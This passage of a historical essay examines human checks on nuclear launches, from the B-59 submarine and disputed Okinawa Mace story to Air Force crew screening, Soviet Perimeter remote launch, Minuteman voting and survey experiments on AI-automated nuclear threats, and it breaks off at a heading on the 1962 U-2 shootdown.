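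*New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) uses eyewitness interviews to argue that strain, bad communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once. Three men who were aboard B-59 say that Savitsky gave the order. Arkhipov's talk is also some evidence for their account. He was furious about the 1995 newspaper article that had made Orlov's story public, and he called it part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. He attacked the motives behind it at length but never said that its facts were wrong, and instead asked why the submarine had not used its weapons.

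These men's agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers, because they were old comrades recalling events of thirty or more years before, and Orlov's version was already famous by the time of the later accounts. Drent warns of *vranyo*, a Russian tradition of embroidering a good story. His best example is the claim by Mozgovoi's sources that the carrier's Tracker aircraft strafed the sea behind the submarine with machine guns. Trackers had no machine guns, and their crews did not report firing rockets either.

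In the later accounts, the aircraft responsible is a different one, a Neptune. Gary Slaughter, an American signaller on *Cony*, remembered it dropping incendiary devices that gave off blinding flashes to trigger its cameras. Men coming up from a dim, airless hull could have mistaken these for gunfire. If they did, the report of 300 shells may be an honest error, and Savitsky's belief that he was under attack is more credible, though the details are less reliable.

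Some historians think the danger was small in any case. Voorhees (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, compared nine published accounts and found many contradictions. He concluded that nobody involved should be called "the man who saved the world" and that good luck does not explain the peaceful outcome. Radchenko, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, endorses another historian's view that the chance of Savitsky starting a nuclear war was "exceedingly small".

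Savitsky probably did tell his crew to ready the torpedo, at least once. The National Security Archive writes that he called for a launch, but in the detailed accounts he orders the crew to prepare the weapon, and a frightened captain might give that order and still hold off firing. Arkhipov probably helped to calm him, though no two accounts agree on how.

### The supposed three-officer rule

Many retellings add that Savitsky could not fire without the agreement of both Maslennikov and Arkhipov. Arms Control Wonk (2010) calls it the most important vote of the nuclear age. According to The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020), the agreement of the captain and the political officer would normally have been enough, and Arkhipov's was needed only because he happened to be aboard. If these accounts are right, a formal veto prevented the launch.

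The known instructions contain no such rule. The written battle instructions that Arkhipov quoted allowed conventional weapons to be used on the orders of the navy's commander-in-chief or if the submarine came under armed attack. According to Drent, Mozgovoi wrote that the nuclear torpedo could be used only on a special order from the defence minister. In the other 2002 book, by the retired US Navy captain Peter Huchthausen, an admiral gives oral permission to fire it if the Americans attack, but Huchthausen made up the dialogue. Later in the book, a captain opens his secret orders and finds the rule that Mozgovoi described. The National Security Archive also reports oral instructions to use the torpedo, but only if an American attack had holed the hull.

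These rules conflict on when a captain could fire, and none specifies whose agreement he needed on board. The written rule gave Savitsky no authority to fire without word from Moscow, whatever his officers thought. The Archive's oral rule gave him none either, since nobody claims that the hull was holed. Only the permission in Huchthausen's dialogue might have covered him, if he took the signalling charges for an attack.

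The idea of a vote may come from Orlov's remark that Savitsky consulted two officers before surfacing, but that doesn't mean he needed their consent. Savranskaya, who knows the Russian sources better than most, told the Guardian in 2022 that two other officers would have had to confirm a launch order, so she may have evidence beyond the published instructions. Until someone produces it, the confirmation rule is better treated as hearsay.

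Arkhipov's standing was less clear. Savitsky commanded the boat, while Arkhipov held the same rank but a more senior post, as chief of staff of the brigade. (Peace News describes him as the commander of all four submarines, but by Dubivko's account that was Vitaly Agafonov, who sailed on B-4.) Drent describes Savitsky and Arkhipov as sharing command, which would have made it hard for the captain to ignore Arkhipov even if no regulation required him to listen.

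### What kind of check he was

If there was a veto, it was a designed checkpoint that other navies could copy, but that version has the weakest evidence. The only formal safeguard with a reasonable source is the requirement for the minister's order, which depended on a radio link that Savitsky could not get to work. He could still have obeyed the rule by not firing, but he wanted to know whether war had begun, and the rule gave him no way to find out.

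Most of the testimony is consistent with a colleague calming Savitsky, and that depended on who was aboard. The brigade had spread its staff officers among the four submarines because they were going to a new base, so B-59 carried an officer who was not an ordinary subordinate of the captain. A junior lieutenant who had seen the same signal lamp might not have shouted at his captain, and the captain might not have listened. The special officer who looked after the torpedo was another possible check, since Savitsky's order had to go through him, but Orlov doesn't say whether that officer obeyed.

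The blocked hatch, if it mattered, caused a delay of a few seconds, which was useful only because Arkhipov could learn something in that time. Underwater, he and Savitsky had heard the same noises and could not test what they meant, and the flat batteries would soon have forced the boat to surface whoever won the argument. On the bridge, he could see the American ships. In Plokhy's version, he could also read an apology sent by *Cony*'s captain, William Morgan, who did not know that the submarine was carrying a nuclear weapon.

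## Have launch crews refused to fire, and are they allowed to?

Savitsky had a nuclear weapon but no order to use it. A land-based missile crew is more likely to receive an order with the right codes and have no way to find out why it was sent. Only one story of a crew that received such an order and held back has become well known. It takes place before dawn on 28 October 1962 on Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American rule. In the Atlantic, where American destroyers were hunting B-59, it was still the afternoon of the 27th.

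### The order to the Mace crews

The story comes from John Bordne, then a young airman who maintained the flight controls of Mace B cruise missiles. Each missile carried a 1.1-megaton warhead and could fly about 2,200 kilometres. *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* (Ota, 2015), an article for the Japanese news agency Kyodo, first reported the claim. Seven months later, *The Okinawa Missiles of October* (Tovish, 2015) gave a much fuller version, drawn from a three-hour interview, more than 50 emails and a chapter of Bordne's unpublished memoir.

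Bordne describes four launch sites with two crews each and four missiles per crew, or 32 missiles in all. Midway through each shift, a major at the operations centre radioed every crew a time check, a weather report and a string of code. Normally the first part of the code did not match the crews' own. In a drill, the first part matched but the second did not. Commanders had told the crews that drills would stop once the alert level reached DEFCON 2, one step short of war. That night both parts matched, and Captain William Bassett, who led Bordne's crew and was the senior officer on shift at the sites, opened a pouch and found that the third part matched too.

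Bassett was suspicious because he expected a launch order only at DEFCON 1, which nobody had declared. His crew wondered whether the enemy had jammed the announcement, or whether an attack had begun and commanders had skipped a step in the rush. But Okinawa would have been an early target, and they had felt no explosion. When Bassett read out the target list, three of their four targets were not in Russia. He kept the doors of those three missiles shut, opened the fourth slightly, and advised the other crews to do the same. Then he asked the major to repeat the transmission, pretending it had been unclear and hoping someone at the centre would notice a mistake. The major repeated the same code.

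All of one crew's targets were in Russia, and its launch officer, a lieutenant, decided to launch. According to Bordne, Bassett told the other launch officer at that site to send two armed airmen to shoot the lieutenant if he tried to launch without either DEFCON 1 or Bassett's spoken approval. Bassett then phoned the major and told him to raise the alert to DEFCON 1 or order the missiles to stand down. The major radioed a stand-down order. Bordne says the Air Force later court-martialled the major. He also says Bassett, who died in 2011, told the crew that the major had lost rank and had to retire.

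Even in this version, Bassett never quite refused. He delayed, asked for the order to be repeated, and said under what condition he would fire. He could do this because he had phone lines to the other crews and to the man who had sent the order.

### Whether it happened

Ota found a second veteran who confirmed Bordne's account anonymously, and Ota has declined to name him. Blair also supported publication. In an email printed with Tovish's article, he called the sequence plausible because the military had sent real launch orders by mistake at other times. During the 1967 Middle East war, the crew of a nuclear-armed aircraft on a carrier received an attack order instead of an exercise message. In the early 1970s, SAC retransmitted an exercise launch order as a real one. Blair knew about this because missile crews were briefed on it soon afterwards. But in both cases the message failed the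 code or format check, so nobody had to question an order that looked authentic.

The most detailed rebuttal is *Near Nuclear Launch* (Mindling, 2025), which Mindling wrote in January 2016. He maintained Mace missiles in Germany and co-wrote a history of them. Bordne told him the story while he was researching that book in 2006 and 2007, but Mindling left it out because he could not corroborate it. His objections, and those of other Mace veterans, vary in strength.

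The weakest objection to Bordne's account concerns the equipment. Carlo Croce, a former launch officer on Okinawa, told Mindling that crews had no pouches and no launch keys, only keys to a locked bookcase that held the authentication cards. But Croce arrived in 1965, after the crisis. *Okinawa near nuclear launch* (Perkins and Tritten, 2015) reproduces emails between a Stars and Stripes reporter and the head of a missile veterans' association, who said he did not believe Bordne either but remembered two pouches and two keys from an earlier launch system. Bill Horn, who was on duty at Bordne's own site during the crisis, remembered a sealed canvas bag of countdown instructions.

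The alert level is a bigger problem for Bordne's account. Mindling found no record that the missile group or the headquarters above it ever went to DEFCON 2, and SAC was the only American force he could find that did. Another Okinawa veteran, Larry Havemann, also remembers DEFCON 2, so Bordne did not just invent it, but both men could be thinking of SAC's alert. A launch order would have looked even stranger at a lower alert level, so the discrepancy alone does not undermine Bassett's doubts. But Mindling also says that Mace crews were on permanent quick-reaction alert and could receive a launch order at any DEFCON level. If so, Bassett had no reason to wait for DEFCON 1.

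Croce also said that only the planners knew the targets, so no crew could have read them out. Bordne had once said much the same. In *Seconds Away From Midnight*, Mitchell (2012) asked him where the missiles would have gone, and he replied that for the purpose of the story Mitchell should "just say" that nobody had told the crews. Bordne may have been protecting a secret, but if he was telling the truth, the crew would not have had one of its main reasons for doubting the order.

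Mindling thinks the story about the doors is impossible. The Mace had a jet engine that needed air, so the doors had to be partly open before it could start, and he finds it implausible that anyone could move a 100-ton door by hand. He also calls the order to shoot the lieutenant preposterous, because guards would have treated any attempt to stop a real launch as an enemy action. Bordne told him neither detail in 2006 and 2007. Bordne could not have witnessed the confrontation with the lieutenant, since he heard only Bassett's side of the phone calls.

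The figure of 32 missiles is doubtful too. Havemann told Mitchell that his site was still unfinished in October 1962, and that if things got worse his crew would have to improvise by loading the warheads and covering the launch doors with tarpaulins.

In Mitchell's article, for which he interviewed Bordne, Horn and Havemann, the crews wait for a launch order and the telephone "stayed silent". Bordne had told Mindling about a launch order years earlier, so the article is less damaging to his account than it looks. In *Help with validating historical events* (Perkins and Bordne, 2015), an appeal for witnesses, Bordne explained that the men had given only their unclassified memories in 2012 and that the Air Force had since cleared his memoir. Clearance doesn't mean that the Air Force thought the memoir accurate.

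The lack of other witnesses is harder to explain. There were eight crews of seven men, and most of those 56 people should have known about the order that night or soon after. Horn and Havemann told Ota that they had no direct knowledge of it. Mindling raised the story at a reunion in October 2015, and none of the Okinawa missile group veterans there had heard of it. About six veterans told the Stars and Stripes reporter that the story was false.

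Mindling himself allows that something unusual may have happened on Bordne's shift. A wrongly sent code that someone soon corrected would fit Blair's other examples, and the other details could have been added over half a century of retelling. A court martial should have left records, but Bordne searched for them and found none, and in 2015 the National Security Archive was still waiting for an answer to its request. Some later writing treats the story as fact. *Training and Deployment of America's Nuclear Cold Warriors in Asia*, for example, lists an erroneous launch order that almost started a nuclear war. On the present evidence, the Okinawa story is uncorroborated, and there is no well-documented case of an American missile crew refusing an authentic order.

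### Major Hering's question

There is much better evidence of how the Air Force treated people who said in advance that they might hesitate. The best-known is Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam and was training as a Minuteman launch officer in California in 1973, when President Nixon was in the middle of the Watergate scandal. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, Hering asked his teacher after class how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". He assumed that some check stopped one man from starting a nuclear war on a whim, and he wanted to know what it was.

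The London Review of Books' *The President and the Bomb* adds that Hering was satisfied with the safeguards on the crews but worried that he could see none on the president. His instructor asked him to put the question in writing, and he wrote that there was "a degree of doubt" in his mind about the launches he might have to carry out.

The Air Force took Hering out of the class. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), by a journalist who had followed the case since the 1970s, describes the two years of appeals that followed. Hering told a board of inquiry that his oath required him to carry out lawful orders, so he needed a way to tell whether an order was lawful. The Air Force replied that this was beyond his "need to know". He had been expecting promotion to lieutenant colonel, but the board recommended his discharge and he left the service in 1975. He became a long-haul truck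 driver and later a counsellor. He told Slate that he would ask the question again.

Hering had not refused an order or said that he would. The Air Force could reasonably have told him that no crew can investigate the president's state of mind in the few minutes before a launch, and that any check on the president has to come earlier, but then it would have had to say what that check was. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy blog (2016) that people who ask what stops a president from starting a nuclear war have the logic of the American system backwards. Its designers worried mainly about whether a president's order would get through.

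### How the Air Force selects and drills its crews

Hering's case was one of several. Other trainees who voiced doubts went to court over their discharges, and the judgments describe the screening in detail. Anyone who works with American nuclear weapons must pass a reliability programme, which involves a background investigation, a security clearance, a medical examination and an interview. They must then monitor themselves and report anything that could impair their performance, which for launch officers includes moral doubts.

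The D.C. Circuit's *Vandermolen v. Stetson* (1977) concerned John VanderMolen, an intelligence officer who began missile training in Illinois in 1970. In the first few days, an instructor told the class that anyone with qualms should speak up before the Air Force wasted money on training them. VanderMolen learned that launch officers would not know their missiles' targets and that American strategy might involve destroying large population centres, and he said he could not take part in that. A senior instructor assured him that leaving the course would not harm his career, apart from keeping him away from nuclear weapons. The Air Force then withheld his promotion to captain and discharged him within a year. The court ordered his reinstatement because the board that removed him from training had denied him a lawyer, a transcript and other procedural rights.

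In 1980 the Air Force assigned Captain Larry Tilley, who had spent four years on a Titan missile crew as an enlisted man, to launch officer training against his wishes. He objected to using nuclear weapons offensively. Days later he was told in a briefing that an unprovoked first strike would be against US policy, and he said that in that case he could turn the key. The Air Force removed him anyway, saying he would want to know the circumstances of a launch and agree with it first. The U.S. Claims Court (1989) found no such demand in the records of his interviews and ruled the discharge unlawful.

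But in the same judgment, the court insisted that the Air Force could keep such a man out of a launch post. It wrote that there was no room in a missile silo for "any wavering or hesitation", and it listed conditions that an officer may not attach to turning the key, such as that the launch be wholly retaliatory or that the target be military. It also noted that, in the way crews train, only the codes distinguish a real launch from a practice one. A crew that has turned its keys in hundreds of drills will do so almost automatically, which makes it faster in a real attack and less likely to stop if the order is a mistake.

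The court objected to the punishment. It reasoned that if officers lose their careers for reporting a doubt, those who want to stay in the service will say nothing, and unreliable officers will remain at their posts. An Air Force official had disclosed in Tilley's case that the service separated 49 missile officers on such grounds between fiscal years 1979 and 1985, about seven a year.

Six years later the same court, by then renamed the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, reversed its position in *Lee v. United States* (1995). A second lieutenant training on cruise missiles in 1989 had told his instructors that he was unsure whether he could carry out a valid launch order. They had required trainees to disclose any such reservations and, by his account, had promised that nobody would suffer for it. The Air Force gave him an honourable discharge for substandard performance. The judge accepted that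 the policy might be "questionable" but held that the regulations left the decision to the Air Force, and he overruled Tilley's case to the extent that it conflicted.

These cases are decades old and concern trainees, but they show which people the Air Force removed. Some of the officers who reached the silos must have had no doubts, and others had learned to keep quiet about them. Those who kept quiet might still refuse a strange order, but neither their commanders nor anyone who counted on crews as a safeguard against a reckless president would know who they were.

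### A hesitation as a failure

US Strategic Command also measures how reliably an order leads to a launch. Its Instruction 526-01, dated June 2020, sets guidelines for testing nuclear weapon systems. It defines "command and control procedures reliability" as the probability that crews receive a valid emergency action message and do everything needed to commit the weapon when directed. The Nautilus Institute obtained the instruction under freedom of information law, and *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines it at length.

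Each military service has to estimate how likely the crew is to receive the message and, if it does, how likely it is to complete every step within the system's time limit. The crew must decode, validate and authenticate the message, then unlock and release the weapon. In a hypothetical example, if 98 per cent of crews receive the message and 97 per cent of those finish in time, the reliability is 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95 per cent.

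Hayes quotes no rule about crews who hesitate, but the definition implies that a crew that stopped to ask why the order had come would miss the time limit and lower the figure, just as a crew with a broken receiver would. If Bordne's story were true and the major's codes counted as valid, Bassett's crew would have counted as a failure. The measure covers only valid messages, so a crew gains nothing for rightly rejecting a false one. A commander who wanted to improve the figure would have reason to remove pauses from the procedure.

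The measure in the instruction is meant for finding weaknesses and trends, and planners do not include it when they predict whether a warhead will reach its target. They multiply the probabilities that the weapon survives until launch, works, penetrates the enemy's defences, and does not hit terrain on the way. The plans therefore treat the crews' obedience as certain. Hayes gives the example of a missile that works 90 per cent of the time and a crew that receives and acts on a valid order 85 per cent of the time. The combined chance is 76.5 per cent, but the plan would use 90. He worries that this omission makes commanders too confident in their ability to strike as planned.

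Tests cannot show whether that is right. Under the instruction, flight tests should start with an exercise message where feasible, and twice a year the Air Force runs simulated Minuteman launches in which crews turn their keys and the process stops just short of firing. These exercises can reveal slow or careless crews but little about who would refuse a real order, because crews have no moral reason to refuse a launch that will kill no one.

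### What the law asks, and of whom

American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. The *Manual for Courts-Martial*, the rulebook for US military trials, lets a court infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and anyone who disobeys such an order does so at their own risk. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A launch officer could recognise an order to shoot prisoners as illegal from its content alone, but the legality of a launch order depends on what the missiles will hit and why, which the officer doesn't know. One crew's refusal would not stop a Minuteman launch.

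So the duty to refuse matters most among the senior officers who know what the president wants to hit and why. At a November 2017 hearing on the president's nuclear authority (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2017), a senator from Maryland said that voters at his town halls increasingly asked whether the president could really order a nuclear attack without any controls. He linked their concern to President Trump's threats against North Korea. Kehler, the former STRATCOM commander, testified that the military must refuse an illegal nuclear order and that the usual tests of military necessity and proportionality apply. He said that if he had doubts, he would tell the president he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen then, Kehler said he didn't know. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, pointed out that a president could replace a commander who resisted.

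Senior officials have reportedly tried to create a check of their own at least twice. In 1974, as the Watergate scandal worsened, Nixon was drinking heavily, and he is said to have told dinner guests that he could leave the room and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. According to Slate, defence secretary James Schlesinger reportedly sent word down the chain of command that anyone who received "unusual orders" from the president should check with him first. The claim is secondhand. If Schlesinger did this, he added a checkpoint that appeared in no procedure. It would have worked only if the officers who received Nixon's order chose to phone Schlesinger before carrying it out.

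The second attempt came in January 2021, after a crowd of President Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, phoned General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to ask what would stop an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. Freethought Blogs' *Checks on the president's ability to fire nuclear weapons* (2021) quotes the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, who wrote that she called Trump crazy and Milley told her, "I agree with you on everything." They also wrote in their book that Milley then gathered the officers who run the Pentagon's command centre and reminded them that the procedure for a nuclear order included him.

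The chairman advises the president but does not command the forces, so Milley had no power to approve or block a launch. He told senators later that year that he was part of the chain of communication, not the chain of command. Critics thought he had undermined civilian control of the military, and some called for his dismissal. Their criticism was fair if he meant to block an order, but if he only insisted on joining the call, he was asking for what the procedure already provides. Blair found that advisers have sometimes failed to join such calls in time. A chairman who has alerted the duty officers beforehand is less likely to be left out.

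The wider argument about illegal orders returned in November 2025, when six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, released a video telling service members that they "can refuse illegal orders". They restated existing law and did not discuss nuclear weapons. The Trump administration reacted angrily, and the Pentagon moved to reduce the retired rank of one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy captain. In January 2026 Kelly sued the defence secretary, arguing among other things that the move violated his right to free speech.

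The dispute did not solve Hering's problem for launch crews. A soldier who doubts an ordinary order may have time to ask a military lawyer and will usually know what the order is for, while a missile officer has only a coded message and minutes to act on it. The safest time to raise a doubt would be in training, but after *Lee* the Air Force can discharge an officer for doing so.

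## Which launch systems were built to work without the crew?

An air force can deal with hesitant launch crews by screening them, drilling them and discharging those with doubts, or engineers can build a system that sends the launch command straight to the missile. The Soviet Union did this with its silos, and the United States built a backup that lets a crew in an aircraft launch the missiles in place of the underground crew. Both countries mainly feared that an attack would kill the crews or cut them off. Remote launch also bypasses a crew that is alive but unwilling to fire, whether or not the planners intended this.

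### Firing the silos from Moscow

In the 1960s, Soviet launch orders travelled from the General Staff to the missile units over ordinary military communications. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) traces the change from this arrangement to a dispute between missile designers. A high-level commission settled the dispute by recommending that the country rely on absorbing an attack and then retaliating. That required silos strong enough to survive and a command system that could still reach them after warheads had landed. The system's designers studied how many people should take part in the launch decision. They also aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

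The General Staff ended up with two ways to launch. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, it could send the codes to individual commanders, whose crews would carry out the launch, much as in the American system. It could also launch land-based missiles remotely from command centres around Moscow and elsewhere, bypassing the crews and everyone between them and the General Staff.

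Because Soviet launches did not depend on the crews, the safeguards had to be higher in the chain of command. One was the preliminary command, which had to come before any launch order. Podvig also thinks the General Secretary almost certainly could not issue a launch order alone, because the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also had to be on the call. The Soviet Union therefore had fewer people at the bottom of the chain who could stop a launch than the United States did, but probably more at the top.

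Sources disagree on whether Soviet generals could have fired without the politicians. The Federation of American Scientists says they could, because the General Staff held the codes. Podvig says the preliminary command needed the national leadership's authorization. Both may be right if the Federation is describing what officers could do with the codes and Podvig is describing what the procedure allowed. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the American and Soviet armed forces each had custody of every code needed for an all-out attack. But an American officer who misused the codes would still have needed missile crews to turn their keys, while a Soviet officer using the remote link would not have needed the crews.

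### Perimeter

Because an attack could also destroy the remote links, Perimeter had command rockets as a backup. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart. The launches looked like a routine test. Blair later learned from Russians who had designed and operated the system that the first missile had transmitted the launch order to the second. American officials confirmed key details.

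The exercise began in a simulated war room in Leningrad, where the General Staff sent a message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and after receiving it, the station could operate without further instructions. In a war, if the station's equipment detected both a loss of communications with the General Staff and nuclear explosions nearby, it would assemble a launch order complete with codes and transmit it through a buried antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. The rockets would launch themselves and broadcast the order as they flew over the missile fields. In the test, a single rocket took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia and relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

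*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* adds that the rockets could broadcast for 20 to 50 minutes and that silo missiles could respond without action by the regiment's duty crew. Blair says the same of mobile missiles on trucks. Submarines and bombers could probably receive the signal too, but their crews would presumably still have had to act on it.

Blair called Perimeter a doomsday machine and wrote that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead. The same article says a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes three officers in a deep bunker who were to launch the command rockets once the system had found signs of an explosion and no sign of the leadership.

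Soviet planners considered letting Perimeter launch without its crew. In the original plan, the supreme commander could switch the system on at the first signs of an attack. If its command station then received no order to stop within a set time, the command rockets would launch by themselves. A leader facing a doubtful warning could therefore switch Perimeter on, wait for better information, and cancel if the alarm proved false. If he died in the meantime, the retaliation would go ahead.

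*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reports that the planners rejected the automatic version because they could not be sure they could stop the process once it had begun. Podvig has since found Soviet documents from the 1980s that discuss activating an automatic mode during a "threatening period" and telling the adversary about it. According to those documents, the idea had too little support among the leadership, and the command system never operated that way.

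The decision reversed what happens if nobody acts. With officers in the bunker, the rockets stay on the ground unless someone decides to fire them, whereas under the automatic plan a broken cancellation link would have led to a launch. An officer who is confused, frightened or unconvinced can prevent the launch by doing nothing, even without a working radio.

It is less clear how much judgment those officers were supposed to use. Podvig believes that someone would still have had to assess the situation as a whole, though he says no outsider knows how much freedom the operators had. Blair's phrase about mechanical procedures suggests they had very little. Thompson (2009), a journalist at *Wired*, asked Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on the system, what he would do alone in the bunker. Thompson suggested that soldiers are trained to follow checklists and that any officer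 would surely launch. Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

The officers would also have little information, since they would be underground, out of contact with their superiors, and dependent on sensors that might be wrong. RAND treats a false indication of nuclear attack by this system as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war, along with a false early warning and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia. The conditions are still stricter than those for launch on warning. The sensors must register actual explosions and the links to the leadership must be dead, so a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds could not have met them.

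### The American aircraft and the Minuteman vote

If the underground launch centres cannot command America's land-based missiles, officers in an aircraft can do so by radio through the Airborne Launch Control System. Hayes reports that the Air Force launches a missile this way about once a year and regularly tests whether the aircraft's signals reach the silos. Strategic Command grades the results over twelve months, counting a success rate of 99 per cent as fully satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent as unacceptable.

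Like Perimeter, the aircraft can launch missiles whose own crews are dead, but it relies on another crew to receive the order and carry it out. The United States prepared for the loss of its top leaders in a similar way, through predelegation, which gave other people the authority to launch in advance. Blair called this the American version of the doomsday machine, with fewer gadgets and more people authorized to launch.

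The wiring of the Minuteman missiles adds a further check on the underground crews. Each squadron has five launch centres, all connected to the same 50 silos. When the two officers in one centre turn their keys together, the silos register one vote, and an immediate launch requires votes from two centres. A single vote starts a timer, during which a crew in any of the other centres can delay the command. If none does before the timer runs out, the missiles can launch on the one vote, because the other centres may have been destroyed.

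This protects well against two rogue officers, because three or four other crews could stop them. It does much less for a crew that doubts a real order, because two crews' votes are enough to launch. The system was designed so that no small group could start a launch or block one. The timer also shares a weakness with Perimeter's original plan, because the launch goes ahead if nobody objects, although several people would normally be at their posts and able to do so.

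The Air Force's 2023 environmental review for Sentinel, the missile it is developing to replace Minuteman, planned for 24 launch centres in place of the present 45. That number may change, because the service began restructuring the programme in 2024 after its costs rose sharply. With 24 centres, each would be responsible for almost 19 silos on average instead of ten, and fewer crews would probably be on duty at any time. The effect on the check depends on how the new system counts votes. If it still takes two centres to launch and one to object, a rogue crew would face fewer colleagues able to stop it, though one would still be enough.

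### Being able to stop a launch and being able to judge it

Soviet remote launch took away the silo crews' physical ability to stop a missile, so it would have launched even if they had excellent reasons to think the order was a mistake. A Minuteman crew can refuse to turn its keys but has almost no information with which to judge the order. Others, such as the radar crew commander at Beale and probably Petrov in 1983, can use their judgement but have no power to stop what happens next.

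A crew's loss of physical control over a launch is easier to detect than its loss of judgement. An inspector with access to the wiring could establish whether a silo will fire without its crew. But officers can keep their posts and keys and still be unable to exercise judgement, if they get too little information or time, or learn that the only acceptable response is to comply. A promise of human involvement may therefore mean little. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) quotes STRATCOM's pledge to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use, but a crew that turned its keys by reflex would satisfy that pledge.

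### The case for an automatic threat

The fear that led to Perimeter persists. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued since 2019 that the United States needs its own "dead hand" because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave a president too little time to respond. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider has seen the same impulse in war games in which players may lose contact with their forces. Some players handed launch authority to officers at the missile sites. In many games, she said in Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, others wanted to automate the launch completely, though they seldom explained how the machine would decide.

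These arguments are about ensuring retaliation, but Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz examine a more aggressive use. A threat to start a nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal and the leader would have a strong reason to back down. A computer would not back down unless someone programmed it to. A leader who hands the decision to a machine is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window, so that the other driver has to swerve. On this argument, the human ability to stop a launch is a weakness, because an enemy may count on it.

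To test the idea, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) ran three survey experiments in Britain, reported in *Delegating Destruction*. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European NATO countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions said British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. Schwartz and Horowitz then asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO acted, and whether Britain should take part anyway.

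| Participants | Date | Expected chance of Russian nuclear use, automated threat compared with ordinary one | Support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public | February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 Members of Parliament | October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39 per cent for both) | About 9 percentage points lower |

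Each member of the public read one version, while the members of Parliament, a much smaller group, read both in random order. In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9 per cent of those who read about the ordinary one. Even so, 42 to 47 per cent of participants supported defying Putin, depending on the version. For the second study, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override.

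In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), written for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz introduce the results by saying that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. Only the first study clearly found both effects. The second found greater credibility but no significant change in willingness to back down, while the third found greater willingness to back down but no significant change in credibility. The third result is hard to square with the theory that people back down because they think the threat is more likely to be carried out. The researchers suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are possible, but the experiment did not test them.

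In a real crisis, a government would also have to decide whether to believe that the machine was switched on. In the experiments, intelligence agencies confirmed that it was. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat can become more effective as long as the target thinks it might be true. But a leader can hide an override in software, and one who wants to frighten an enemy without losing control has good reason to do so.

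Perimeter is poor evidence for the coercive argument because the Soviet Union kept it secret, and an automatic system can coerce only enemies who know about it. Soviet officials understood this, as the 1980s proposal to notify the adversary shows, but they did not adopt the proposal. The system they built was meant to ensure retaliation. It also required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before it would launch, while the machine in the experiments would fire on detecting conventional missiles or aircraft.

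Most critics of automatic launch concentrate on accidents. Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, attacked the American "dead hand" proposal largely because it could start a war by mistake. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre argue in War on the Rocks (2024) that machines often lack the understanding of context that let Petrov recognize a false alarm. A system would also have almost no real data on nuclear war to learn from. Hackers might trigger a launch or disable the system before an attack. And a machine may act too fast for anyone to correct it. In the 2010 "flash crash", automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, though the market recovered.

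The case for a "dead hand" is weaker for a country whose submarines would survive a first strike, because it could retaliate without an automatic system. Schwartz and Horowitz, who oppose automatic launch systems, suggest that the defensive argument for them might appeal more to leaders whose forces an enemy could destroy.

Participants in the first study put the chance of an accidental Russian launch more than 13 percentage points higher when a machine was in control. The members of Parliament saw no significant difference. Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of an accident could help the side making the threat by giving its opponent another reason to back down. But the threatening side would also face that risk, which led Soviet planners to reject the automatic version of Perimeter.

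## When have local commanders raised the danger themselves?

Soviet planners kept officers in Perimeter's bunker because a person might hold back where a machine would fire, but people can also fire when their leaders would rather they didn't. On 27 October 1962, hours before Savitsky and Arkhipov faced the American destroyers from the bridge of B-59, two Soviet generals in Cuba decided between themselves to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, and its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson, was killed.

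### The U-2 over Cuba

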